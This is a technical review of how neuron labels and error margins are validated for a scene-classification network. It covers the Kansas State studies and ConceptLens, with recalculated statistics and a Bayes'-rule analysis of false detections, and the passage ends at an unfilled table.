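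The cut-offs differ from those in the image studies. A neuron counted as active only if it reached 60% of its highest activation on the test clips, and a label passed if at least 50% of its target clips activated the neuron this strongly. The 60% cut-off makes the test harder than counting any activation above zero, but the 50% cut-off makes it easier than in the image studies. The first step used ten target clips per neuron, so five were enough to pass.

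In the genre network, nine of 32 neurons had confirmed labels, and seven of these were significant. In the instrument network, ten neurons had confirmed labels, and nine of these were significant. Non-target rates among the confirmed neurons ranged from 0% to 30%. These rates are well below those for images, but the stricter definition of "active" could account for much of the difference.

In this design, software assigns the words from measurements, so there is no doubt about which clips fit a label. For genres, the test clips also came from a different music collection. But a listener learns less from a label like "crisp and smooth" than from "crosswalk".

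Das and Hitzler compare the share of validated neurons across the studies and find it similar. The table below gives the underlying counts. The last column applies Holm's correction to the published p-values.

| Study | Neurons in layer | Confirmed in first step | Significant, as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes | 64 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| SUN2012 scenes | 64 | 32 | 29 | 28 |
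| AG News stories | 64 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Music genres | 32 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Instruments | 32 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Across these studies, between a fifth and just under half of the neurons in a layer had labels that passed both steps. The range doesn't show which kind of network is easiest to label, because the studies used different cut-offs, sample sizes and test materials. All five results come from the same research group.

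### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can be too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to pets, or too narrow, such as "dogs" for the same neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 scores for neuron descriptions can detect these mistakes. The paper treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation, so its "precision" is called the target rate here, and its "recall" is called precision.

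This invented example extends one of theirs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show pets, and a neuron activates on exactly those 100. The label "dogs" fits 50 of them, while "animals" fits all 100 and another 100 on which the neuron doesn't activate.

| Label | Target rate | Non-target rate | AUC | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dogs | 100% | 0.5% | 0.997 | 50% | 0.67 |
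| Animals | 50% | 0% | 0.750 | 100% | 0.67 |

The target rate can't distinguish "dogs" from "pets", and the AUC barely can, because the 50 other pets make up so few of the 9,950 non-target photographs. Precision has the opposite weakness and gives "animals" a perfect score. The F-measure, which combines precision and the target rate, detects both mistakes.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks, which they ran on neurons and similar units in image and language models. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they removed the concept from a random half of the images or texts marked as showing it. To imitate one that is too broad, they marked random extra examples until there were about twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They counted any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score had to fall for over 90% of neurons to pass. The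 table gives their results for real networks, averaged across settings:

| Score | Fell when label was too narrow | Fell when label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 46% | 100% |
| Target and non-target rates, combined equally | 64% | 100% |
| AUC | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| F-measure | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
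| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Both steps of the Kansas State test therefore miss many labels that are too narrow. If neuron 1 responds to all kinds of road markings, the label "crosswalk" would still pass both steps. Adding the non-target rate helps only a little when the concept is rare. The same problem arises when a neuron has several unrelated meanings and the label names only one of them.

ECII ranks candidate labels by coverage, which is the same as accuracy on the positive and negative images. Accuracy failed both checks, while the F-measure, which the Kansas State group mentioned as a possible replacement, passed both.

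Perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures precision, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. For example, if a neuron responds only to pets, the label "animals" still fits every image. Some studies of language models have a similar problem because they calculate correlation on a sample in which half the texts are ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Correlation passed both checks with ordinary random sampling, but with this kind of sample it fell for only 60% of neurons when the label was too broad.

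A score that fails a check can still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known meanings, such as those in an output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation did best, at 0.88. The F-measure reached 0.81, the target rate 0.80 and precision 0.67. The target rate may do well here because most of the wrong labels were unrelated to the right one, rather than narrower versions of it.

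### Testing labels with generated pictures

Searching the web works for "crosswalk" but less well for a long or unusual description. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, uses an image generator instead. The label serves as the prompt, and the software compares the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs of random subjects. One of its two scores is AUC, and the other is a difference in means:

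(mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) ÷ standard deviation for control photographs

If the means are 4 and 1 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the score is 2.

CoSy can test any label that a generator can draw, and Zaigrajew and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare LINE with other methods. But both of CoSy's scores are of types that often fail to detect labels that are too narrow, so LINE's labels may have this fault despite its high AUC.

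Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this weakness is hard to avoid with generated pictures. Nobody has checked the control photographs for the concept, so some will contain it, and a stricter score would penalise a correct label when the neuron responds to them. The pictures that the Kansas State group found with other search terms have the same problem.

Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the network. The crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated, so a low score could come from the style of the pictures rather than a bad label.

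Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only for the target rate, measuring precision on existing images labelled by people or another model, and combining the two in an F-measure. For the scene classifier, ADE20K's object annotations could help measure precision, but Dalal and colleagues found them too incomplete to show reliably which photographs lack a concept.

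## Calculating error margins for neurons and groups of neurons

Neuron 43 of the scene classifier passed both label tests as a detector of central reservations, even though 85% of other pictures also activated it. Dalal and colleagues call this percentage the error margin and calculate it at four activation thresholds.

### The formulas and the procedure

Let a(x) be a neuron's activation for image x, and M the highest activation recorded for that neuron. The threshold t is a fraction of M, such as 0.4 for 40%. T is the set of target images and U is the set of non-target images.

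target rate(t) = images in T with a(x) > tM ÷ all images in T

non-target rate(t) = images in U with a(x) > tM ÷ all images in U

The error margin at threshold t is the non-target rate at that threshold. Neither the target rate nor the non-target rate can rise as t increases, because any image above a higher threshold is also above a lower one.

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each neuron, take the three labels with the highest coverage.
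2. Search Google Images for each label and record the neuron's activations for the pictures.
3. Keep a label if more than 80% of its target images activate the neuron at all (t = 0).
4. For each label that remains, calculate the non-target rate above 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of M.

Considering three labels per neuron instead of one raised the number of neurons with a label above the cut-off from 20 to 23. For example, only 21.0% of "sideboard" pictures activated neuron 62, but 83.6% of "buffet" pictures did. A buffet can be a kind of sideboard, but an image search for "buffet" probably also returns tables of food, so the label may have passed because of that other meaning. Testing three labels also gives every neuron more chances to pass by luck.

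Each error margin applies to one neuron-label pair. Neuron 43 also kept the label "mountain", with a target rate of 99.4% and a non-target rate of 88.5%. If a mountain picture activates the neuron, the activation counts as a correct detection for "mountain" but a false alarm for its other label.

### Neuron 43 at four thresholds

The published percentages for "central reservation" fit the following counts, out of 5,630 non-target images:

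| Activation threshold | Non-target images above it | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 4,784 | 85.0% |
| Above 20% of M | 3,265 | 58.0% |
| Above 40% of M | 1,111 | 19.7% |
| Above 60% of M | 164 | 2.9% |

A higher threshold removes most false alarms, but it also loses true detections. Dalal and colleagues publish the target rate only for the lowest threshold, where it is 95.5%, so the table of margins can't show which threshold works best. For example, an error margin of 2.9% would be of little use if only 3% of central reservation pictures exceeded the same threshold.

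In the label test, neuron 43 had a median activation of 3.60 for non-target pictures and 8.08 for target pictures. Since 58.0% of non-target pictures activate it above 20% of M and only 19.7% above 40%, their median should lie between those two thresholds. That would put M between 9 and 18, and the target median between 45% and 90% of M. At least half of the central reservation pictures should therefore activate the neuron above the 40% threshold, but it is unclear whether half would exceed 60%.

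Neuron 1 loses more detections. Raising its threshold from zero to 40%, an activation of 4.36, cuts its error margin from 28.2% to 1.5%, but fewer than half of the held-out crosswalk pictures still count as detections because their median activation was only 4.13. The label "crosswalk" would fail the 80% rule at this threshold, but it stays in the table because the researchers apply that rule only at zero.

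### Requiring several neurons at once

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several neurons to be active together. Because a network can spread information over several neurons, a group may indicate a concept more reliably than any of its members. A group G counts as active if every neuron in it exceeds the same share of its own maximum:

minimum of aᵢ(x)/Mᵢ over all neurons i in G > t

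The least active neuron in a group determines the result, so adding a neuron can never raise the group's target or non-target rate on the same set of images.

Four neurons have labels that include the word "skyscraper". The table shows what happens as the group grows. The target rates are for activations above zero.

| Neurons | Target rate | Non-target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 20% |
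|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

A skyscraper picture is only 1.8 times as likely as a picture of something else to activate neuron 22, but about six times as likely to activate all four neurons. However, 19.4% of skyscraper pictures don't activate the full group, while fewer than 1% don't activate neuron 22.

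Neuron 26 causes most of that loss. Its label is "skyscraper, river", and its target rate in the label test was 77.7%, too low to confirm the label. Adding it to the other three neurons lowers the target rate by 15 percentage points and the non-target rate by 16. This suits someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, but not someone who needs to find every skyscraper.

For some groups, the detection rate for target pictures falls much less. Neurons 3 and 50 both have the label "pillow", with non-target rates of 61.3% and 66.8%. Together they have a non-target rate of 46.5%, and they still detect 97.6% of pillow pictures, less than two percentage points below either neuron alone.

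### Do the neurons make the same mistakes?

If the four skyscraper neurons activated independently on non-target images, their rates would multiply. Neuron 26 has no skyscraper margin of its own, so its figure here comes from the label test:

0.549 × 0.355 × 0.704 × 0.516 = 0.071

If the neurons were activated independently, they would therefore all be active on about 7.1% of non-target images. The published rate is 13.1%, nearly twice as high, so a non-target image that activates one of them is more likely than average to activate the others, perhaps because it shows a city street or a tall building that isn't a skyscraper.

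Differences between the sets of images could explain part of this gap. The percentages for neuron 22 alone fit 156 target and 5,631 non-target images, while those for the groups fit 917 and 26,030. Comparing only the group figures avoids this problem. Neurons 22 and 54 are both active on 47.4% of non-target images, and neurons 26 and 63 on 21.4%. If these two pairs were independent, all four neurons would be active on 10.2%. The other two ways of splitting the group into pairs give 10.5% and 8.3%. All four are actually active on 13.1%, which is higher than any of these estimates, so mixing image sets does not fully explain the overlap.

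The overlap between the neurons' false alarms is far from complete. If neuron 26, the least often active of the four, had false alarms only on pictures that also activated the other three, the group's false alarm rate would be about 35.5%. The group therefore provides more evidence than any single member, but less than four independent detectors would.

For all four neurons above 60%, the published non-target rate is 0.000%, meaning that none of the 26,030 images passed. Without a target rate at that threshold, this result could come from a perfect detector or from one that almost never responds to skyscrapers.

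### Why the researchers tried only related labels

A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible groups, or about 18 quintillion, which is why Dalal and colleagues say they combined only neurons that activate for related labels. For example, they combined neurons 0 and 63 for "building" because neuron 63's label is "edifice, skyscraper". When more than two neurons were related, they tried every combination. For the four skyscraper neurons, these were six pairs, four triples and the full set.

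Testing all 2⁶⁴ groups of neurons is infeasible, but a computer could quickly test every small group using activations it had already recorded. Only 50 of the neurons are ever active, and they form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four.

A better reason for the restriction is that a search through 250,000 groups would find some with excellent rates by chance. When a group's labels are related, we have a reason to expect it to work before seeing its results. The researchers could also have searched more widely on one set of images and then tested the best groups on another. This might have found useful groups whose labels look unrelated, since a label describes only part of what a neuron responds to.

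### Conflicting definitions of "error margin"

The Kansas State papers give conflicting definitions of "error margin". The 2024 analysis and the 2026 journal article define it as the non-target rate, so lower is better. Dalal and Hitzler use the same definition in ConceptLens, where a lower percentage means more confidence in a concept.

In their tutorial, however, Dalal and colleagues define the error margin as the difference between the target and non-target rates, and there a larger margin is better. For neuron 43 at the lowest threshold, the two definitions give very different figures:

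non-target rate: 85.0%

difference: 95.5% − 85.0% = 10.6 percentage points (before rounding the rates)

A margin of 10.6 means the label is nearly useless at that threshold, but a reader who mixed up the definitions could think it means the label is reliable.

The difference, which statisticians call Youden's J, has some merit because it penalises a detector for missing targets as well as for false alarms. But it doesn't show which kind of error is the problem, and calculating it at the higher thresholds would require the unpublished target rates. The agricultural study by Dalal and colleagues avoids thresholds by using Cliff's delta. This is the share of target and non-target image pairs in which the target image has the higher activation, minus the share in which the non-target image does. It equals twice the AUC minus one, so neuron 43's AUC of about 0.78 corresponds to 0.56. This is a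 much better result than 10.6 points suggests, because Cliff's delta also takes into account how strongly the neuron activates.

The tutorial also defines the non-target rate inconsistently. Its list of terms gives the usual definition, but its instructions for testing labels describe the rate as the share of the target images on which any other neuron activates. Sen Sarma and colleagues use similar wording in their SUN2012 study.

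The published SUN2012 figures don't fit that wording. Neuron 36, one of the six "snowy_mountain" neurons, activated on 98.75% of its target pictures. If the researchers tested all six on the same pictures, at least one other neuron was active on 98.75% of neuron 0's target pictures. But neuron 0's published non-target rate is 52.57%. The researchers seem to have calculated the usual rate and described it wrongly.

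The tutorial also leaves error-margin analysis of its SUN2012 and news examples for later, although its tables already list non-target rates for both. Under the 2024 definition, the image rates are error margins at the lowest threshold. Here, "error margin" means the non-target rate at a stated threshold, so lower is better. It differs from the chance that a detection is wrong, which also depends on how common the concept is.

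### Where the non-target images come from

For each label, the researchers reuse images from the searches for other labels as non-target images. Dalal and colleagues (2024) state that none of these images contain the target label, but they don't describe checking this.

Near-synonyms can put target images among the non-target ones, as with GPT-4's kitchen labels. The researchers list separate margins for "road" and "route", but every picture found with either term activated neuron 48. This may be why the non-target rate for "road" is 76.8% in the error-margin analysis but 73.9% in the earlier label test, which didn't include "route". The same problem arises with "closet" and "wardrobe", and with "faucet" and "tap".

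The effect depends on how many hidden targets there are. If they make up a share c of the non-target images and activate the neuron at the usual target rate, the relationship is:

published margin = (1 − c) × true margin + c × target rate

For neuron 54 and the label "skyscraper", the non-target images appear to include 178 pictures found with "edifice, skyscraper" and 112 found with "skyscraper, river". These 290 pictures are 5.2% of the 5,631 images. If all of them show skyscrapers, correcting for them lowers the error margin for activations above zero only slightly, from 70.4% to 68.9%.

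At high thresholds, hidden targets could account for the entire margin. Only 53 non-target images activated neuron 54 above 60% of its maximum. If one in five of the 290 skyscraper pictures did so, they would account for all 53, and none would be real false alarms. Such pictures would also tend to activate all four skyscraper neurons, so they may explain some of the overlap between the neurons' false alarms.

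Easy non-target images make a label look better than it is, the opposite of the effect of hidden targets. Many of the searches were for bathroom, bedroom and kitchen objects, which a road detector should easily reject. Suppose a neuron labelled "crosswalk" activates on 70% of street pictures without a crosswalk and 10% of indoor pictures. If one in five non-target images shows a street and the rest are indoor pictures, the neuron's error margin is 22%. Someone who used the network only on street photographs would see a false-alarm rate of 70%.

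A margin therefore applies to a particular mix of pictures. The researchers then compared their margins with those from ADE20K photographs, which have a different mix.

### Sampling error

Dalal and colleagues publish margins to three decimal places without confidence intervals. For a simple random sample of n images and a measured rate p, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

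For neuron 43 above 40% of its maximum, p is 0.197 and n is 5,630:

0.197 ± 1.96 × √(0.197 × 0.803/5,630) = 0.197 ± 0.010

The interval runs from about 18.7% to 20.8%, so even the first decimal place of the published 19.734% is uncertain.

The true uncertainty is greater, because the images are not a simple random sample. They come from about 45 searches, averaging 125 images each, and images from one search tend to resemble each other. If one image of a road activates neuron 43, the next one probably will too, so the second image adds less information than an unrelated one would.

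Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, where m is the number of images per search and ρ measures how similar images from the same search are:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 124 × 0.1 = 13.4. The interval would be √13.4 ≈ 3.7 times as wide, running from about 16% to 24%. The value 0.1 is invented, but the researchers could estimate ρ from their activations by comparing the rates for different searches.

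Neuron 18 shows how much the choice of searches can matter. Its target rate for "slope" is 92.1% in both the label test and the error-margin analysis, but its non-target rate is 69.9% in the first and 64.5% in the second. The neuron, label and threshold are the same, so the 5.4-point gap probably comes from the different non-target pictures. Simple random sampling would rarely produce a gap that large with thousands of images in each set.

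## Whether the margins hold on a second set of images

An error margin that changes a lot from one set of images to the next doesn't help anyone who wants to use the neuron on new images. Dalal and colleagues therefore treat their margins from web images as upper limits and check them on photographs from ADE20K. For example, 12.4% of web images without a buffet activated neuron 62 above 20% of its maximum, so they predict that at most 12.4% of other images without a buffet will do so. They expected the ADE20K rates to be similar to the web rates or lower.

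### Adding the missing annotations

The researchers picked 1,050 ADE20K photographs at random. The collection's own object lists were too incomplete for this purpose, because photographs with unlisted targets would count as non-target images and raise the measured rate, as with near-synonyms in the web searches.

To fill the gaps, Dalal and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They divided the photographs into 35 batches of 30, and five people annotated each batch by ticking all the concepts that applied to each photograph from a list of 33. The researchers paid $5 for a batch and expected it to take about 40 minutes, or 80 seconds per photograph. That isn't long for a list that includes "road", "route", "road and car", "road and automobile" and "route and car" as separate options.

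The researchers used the workers' selections as annotations but don't say what they did when the five people disagreed. If one tick was enough to record a concept, careless ticks would have added concepts that weren't in the images.

The results suggest that this, or something like it, happened. The article doesn't give the number of non-target photographs for each concept, but readers can often work it out from the published percentages. For "building and dome", the only number that fits the percentages is 577. If the researchers used all 1,050 photographs, they counted the other 473 as showing a building and a dome. Domes are far less common than that, so many of these photographs probably showed a building without one.

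Such mistakes make the false-alarm rates on ADE20K too low. A neuron labelled "building and dome" is most likely to give false alarms on photographs of buildings without domes, and wrongly counting those photographs as targets removes them from the calculation. At the lowest threshold, this label's rate fell the most of all 33 labels, from 78.2% on web pictures to 26.2% on ADE20K.

### The published result

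Dalal and colleagues compared 132 pairs of rates, one for each of 33 concepts at each of four activation thresholds. They ran a Mann-Whitney test on each pair to check whether the rate was higher on the web pictures, and called a concept "confirmed" at a threshold if the p-value was below 0.05. This happened 13, 15, 21 and 23 times at the successive thresholds, or 72 times in all.

They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the confirmed concepts. This test ranks the differences between each concept's two rates by size and compares the total rank of the falls with that of the rises. At the lowest threshold, all 13 confirmed concepts had lower rates on ADE20K. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all 13 falling would be 1/2¹³, or 0.00012, which is the published p-value. Pooling all 72 differences gave a p-value of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

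*Visualising Hidden Neuron Activations with Error Margins* concludes that the margins generalise well and are reliable enough for practical use. It reports that neuron 62 behaved differently on the two sets of images, but argues that such differences strengthen the findings because the method still produced significant results.

### Comparing the rates directly

The published rates look less favourable. The ADE20K rate is higher than the web rate in 43 of the 132 comparisons, and 33 of these are at the two highest thresholds.

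| Activation threshold | Concepts with a higher rate on ADE20K | "Confirmed" concepts | Confirmed concepts with a higher rate on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 5 of 33 | 13 | 0 |
| Above 20% | 5 of 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Above 40% | 15 of 33 | 21 | 8 |
| Above 60% | 18 of 33 | 23 | 11 |

Some of the increases are large:

| Concept | Threshold | Web pictures | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | Above 20% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
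| Open fireplace and coffee table | Above 20% | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Crosswalk | Above 40% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Road and automobile | Above 40% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Crosswalk | Above 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The researchers use the first row to illustrate what an upper limit means. The rate on ADE20K was more than twice that limit, and "buffet" also exceeded its limit at the other three thresholds.

The crosswalk results show how a limit can hold at a low threshold and fail at a higher one. Neuron 1 activated on 21.5% of non-target images in ADE20K, compared with 28.2% of those from the web. But about three quarters of its false alarms on ADE20K exceeded 20% of its maximum activation, compared with only a quarter of those on the web, so raising the threshold removed a smaller share of the ADE20K false alarms.

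The road detector, which requires neurons 48 and 51 to be active together, shows the same pattern. Its rate above zero falls from 44.6% on web images to 8.5% on ADE20K, but its rate above 40% rises from 3.5% to 4.3%.

### Problems with the tests

The test for a higher web rate confirmed concepts 21 times when their web rate was lower, which it should not do. For crosswalks at the 40% threshold, the published p-value is 0.0006, but a one-sided test in the stated direction should have given a value close to 1.

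Other p-values don't fit the percentages either:

- For "building", the rate above zero falls from 43.4% to 11.5%, with a p-value of 0.018. Above 40% it falls only from 2.3% to 1.5%, but the p-value is 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.
- The fall for "road" from 44.6% to 8.5% is not among the confirmed results, while a fall for "tap and crapper" from 70.6% to 62.2% is.
- For "skyscraper" above 60%, the web rate is zero and the ADE20K rate fits one photograph in 864. The p-value is 6 × 10⁻²⁶, which no test of the two rates could produce from a single photograph.

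The researchers may have compared the activations themselves rather than how often they exceeded the threshold. Whatever the cause, "confirmed" here doesn't mean that the limit held.

Using only confirmed concepts in the Wilcoxon tests also favours the researchers' conclusion. At the lowest threshold, this leaves out all five concepts with higher rates on ADE20K. The effect is smaller at other thresholds, but it matters at 40%, where the published p-value of 0.048 is only just significant. Repeating that test with the published rates for all 33 concepts gives a p-value of about 0.10.

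The p-values published for the 60% threshold are also inconsistent. The 2024 conference paper by Dalal and colleagues gives a value below 0.05 in its summary table, but the 2026 journal article lists 0.058 and still describes the results at every threshold as significant. Even 0.058 seems too low, because the 23 pairs of rates listed for this test give about 0.29. The same calculation reproduces the other published Wilcoxon results, including the pooled one, so 0.058 is probably a mistake. With all 33 concepts, the p-value is about 0.5, so there is no sign of an overall fall.

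The pooled result doesn't show this because the test ranks differences in percentage points. A fall from 78% to 26% counts far more than a rise from 0.5% to 2.9%, although the second is nearly a sixfold increase. The 23 largest differences are all falls, and 22 of them come from the two lowest thresholds. The 72 differences also aren't independent, since many involve the same neuron at several thresholds or with several similar labels. For example, neuron 29 appears with "lid and soap dispenser", "faucet and flusher" and "potty and flusher".

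The main problem is that these tests check for an average difference between two sets of images, and better calculations would not fix that. Rates can fall on average while many individual limits fail. A user who relies on the crosswalk margin is not helped by a large fall in false alarms for domes.

### Testing a limit

To test a limit directly, we can ask how many false alarms to expect if the true rate were exactly at the limit. With n non-target photographs and a limit L, the chance of k or fewer false alarms is:

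P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) Lⁱ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i photographs from n. If this probability is below 0.05, the true rate is probably under the limit. If the chance of k or more false alarms is below 0.05, the true rate is probably over it. If neither is below 0.05, the sample is too small to decide. Without this third outcome, a reader could easily treat a lack of evidence against a limit as evidence for it.

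For crosswalks above 40%, L is 0.01524. The researchers don't publish n and k, but the ADE20K percentages fit 77 false alarms in 787 photographs, so we assume those counts. If the false alarm rate were at the limit, we would expect 12, and the chance of 77 or more would be less than 10⁻³⁰, so the limit clearly fails. The web margin is itself an estimate, but even with a limit of 2%, we would expect only about 16 false alarms.

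The limit for central reservations at the same threshold holds much better. The percentages are consistent with 133 false alarms in 891 photographs, compared with about 176 expected if the true rate were at the limit of 19.7%. The chance of so few at that rate is below 0.001, which is good evidence that the true rate on ADE20K is under the limit.

The table applies this test to all 132 comparisons, with sample sizes inferred from the percentages in the same way:

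| Activation threshold | Probably under the limit | Probably over the limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 20% | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| Above 40% | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Above 60% | 7 | 5 | 21 |

These counts are approximate because they assume that the web margins are exact and that the photographs are a simple random sample, and because they depend on the workers' annotations. With 132 comparisons, a few could also be in the wrong column by chance. For skyscrapers above 60%, the limit is zero, so the single false alarm exceeded it.

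At the lowest threshold, 28 of the 33 limits pass. But many of them, such as the 85% for central reservations, are so high that passing means little. The web margin is also a poor estimate of the ADE20K rate because the rates fall by such different amounts, about an eighth for "tap and crapper" and about four fifths for "road".

The evidence against the limits is clearest at the 40% threshold, where almost as many fail as pass. At 60%, more concepts have higher rates on ADE20K, but most of the increases involve so few photographs that they could be chance. For example, "closet and air conditioning" had nine false alarms when about eight were expected.

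The margins are therefore least dependable at the high thresholds, where they look most impressive. Checking a margin as small as 1% takes many photographs. Even if a neuron's true rate were 0.5%, a test would need about 1,200 non-target photographs to have a better than even chance of showing that the rate was under 1%, and none of the 33 concepts had more than 1,050.

### ADE20K was not new to the network

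The researchers had already used photographs from ADE20K to train this network and name its neurons, and they don't say whether they excluded those photographs from the 1,050 they picked for this test. Even if they did, the test photographs would still resemble the training photographs.

This may explain why most rates fall at the lowest threshold. A network learns to separate the scenes in its training set, so its neurons may stay inactive more often on familiar photographs without the target concept than on web pictures, which include drawings and product shots. If so, the rates are lower on ADE20K because its photographs are familiar, and the same neurons could have higher rates on photographs from another source.

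The mix of scenes could matter just as much, for example if ADE20K has a larger share of streets than the web searches. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, found that other concept-based explanations varied greatly with the image collection used to produce them, and concluded that they may not apply outside that collection.

A more convincing test would use enough photographs from a third source, such as pictures users take themselves, to check the low margins. It would also need annotators who judge one concept at a time, and a stated rule for settling disagreements.

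## What an error margin says about one image, and how ConceptLens shows it

An error margin describes thousands of photographs, but someone who uploads one photograph to ConceptLens wants to know whether that photograph shows a crosswalk. Dalal and Hitzler built the tool to show users what a neuron has detected and how far to trust that detection. The margin alone isn't enough to judge how far to trust it, because that also depends on how common crosswalks are.

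### From a photograph to a bar chart

The user uploads a photograph or picks one from a gallery, and ConceptLens turns the scene classifier's 64 activations into a bar chart of detected concepts, with an error percentage for each. The slow work of naming the neurons and measuring their margins is already done, so the chart appears almost at once. The percentages were measured on other pictures, so if two photographs activate a neuron above the same threshold, its label has the same margin for both.

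In the published example, a street scene, "cross_walk" and "road" have low error percentages, while "automobile" and "central_reservation" have higher ones. The higher error for "central_reservation" is expected, since neuron 43 activates on 85% of pictures without a central reservation.

"Automobile" is harder to explain. It has no entry in the published margins, and the closest label is "road and automobile", for neuron 51. At each of the four activation thresholds, that label has a slightly lower margin than "road", for example 16.1% against 17.7% for activations above 20%. If the tool used these figures with one threshold for every concept, "automobile" would look at least as certain as "road". The margin may instead depend on how strongly each neuron activated, or come from figures that are not in the published table.

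Neither Dalal and Hitzler nor the 2026 journal article by Dalal and colleagues specifies which threshold the displayed percentage refers to. In the street-corner photograph from the introduction, where neuron 1 had an activation of 5 (46% of its maximum), the margin for "crosswalk" could be 28.2%, 6.8% or 1.5%, depending on whether the threshold is zero, 20% or 40%.

The wording around the chart may also mislead people. Dalal and Hitzler write that the percentages let users gauge the confidence of the network's predictions, but the network only predicts which of ten scene types a photograph belongs to. A low margin beside "crosswalk" doesn't show that the network is confident the photograph is of a street. Anyone who learned the term "error margin" from the tutorial by Dalal and colleagues, where a larger margin is better, would also mistake the chart's high margins for good ones.

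Dalal and Hitzler warn that results may vary for images outside the ten scene types. A photograph of a beach still produces 64 activations, so ConceptLens can still chart it, but the error margins would not show that the network was never trained on beach scenes.

Neither publication reports a user study of the tool. The crowd workers in the group's other studies annotated photographs or chose between written explanations, and none interpreted a ConceptLens chart. Dalal and Hitzler list improving the interface through user feedback as future work.

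### How many of the bars are false?

A margin of 20% may sound tolerable for one label, but a chart covers many labels, and their false alarms add up. If a picture shows none of the 33 concepts with published margins, every detection is false. Adding the 33 margins together gives the average number of false detections to expect:

| Activation threshold | False detections, using web margins | False detections, using ADE20K rates |
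|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Above 20% | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Above 40% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Above 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum is valid even when neurons activate falsely on the same images, because this overlap affects how the false alarms cluster but not their average number. The sum assumes that the picture is typical of each concept's non-target images. Some labels share a neuron, so one false activation could add two or three bars.

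At the lowest threshold, a picture with none of the listed concepts could easily produce a chart showing more than a dozen of them. A threshold of 40% or 60% gives a much cleaner chart but hides many concepts that are in the picture.

### The claim about buffets

In their 2024 error-margin analysis, Dalal and colleagues explain what a margin means for a new image, using neuron 62, labelled "buffet", as an example. The neuron activated above 20% of its maximum on 12.374% of web pictures without a buffet. If the rate is no higher for other images, they write, an activation above this 20% threshold means that the neuron has detected a buffet, and the detection is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". The journal article repeats the claim.

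This confuses the false-positive rate with the share of detections that are wrong. To get from one to the other, we need Bayes' rule.

Let b be the base rate of buffets, t the target rate and f the non-target rate. Out of N pictures, bN show a buffet, and btN of those activate the neuron. The other (1 − b)N pictures don't show one, but (1 − b)fN of them activate it anyway. Dividing the false activations by all activations gives:

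chance that a detection is wrong = (1 − b)f ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f]

Dalal and colleagues publish both rates for neuron 62 at the lowest threshold, where t is 83.6% and f is 32.7%. The table shows what happens with 1,000 pictures if buffets are rare or common:

| | Buffets in 5% of pictures | Buffets in 50% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a buffet | 50 | 500 |
| Of these, pictures that activate the neuron | 42 | 418 |
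| Pictures without a buffet | 950 | 500 |
| Of these, pictures that activate the neuron | 311 | 164 |
| Share of detections that are wrong | 88% | 28% |

Both columns use the same neuron and margin, but the first has so many pictures without buffets that a third of them far outnumber the pictures with buffets.

For the researchers' claim to be true, the chance that a detection is wrong must be no higher than f:

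(1 − b)f ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f] ≤ f

Dividing both sides by f and multiplying out gives:

1 − b ≤ bt + (1 − b)f

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − b)(1 − f) ≤ bt, which we can rearrange as:

b ÷ (1 − b) ≥ (1 − f) ÷ t

With the 12.374% margin, the right-hand side is 0.876 ÷ t. The target rate t above the 20% threshold isn't published, but it can't exceed 83.6%, the rate at the lowest threshold. Even at 83.6%, the right-hand side is 1.05, so the claim would hold only if buffets appeared in at least 51% of pictures, which is true of few people's photo collections. If only 60% of buffet pictures exceeded the 20% threshold, buffets would have to appear in 59% of pictures.

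Even if the neuron had a perfect target rate and a margin close to zero, the condition would be b ≥ 1/2, so the claim would hold only if the concept appeared in at least about half of all pictures.

### The same calculation for other labels

The next table applies Bayes' rule to four labels at the lowest threshold. The last column shows how common a concept must be for the chance that a detection is wrong to be no higher than the margin.

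| Label and neurons | Error margin | Wrong if base rate is 2% | Wrong if base rate is 10% | Wrong if base rate is 50% | Base rate the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
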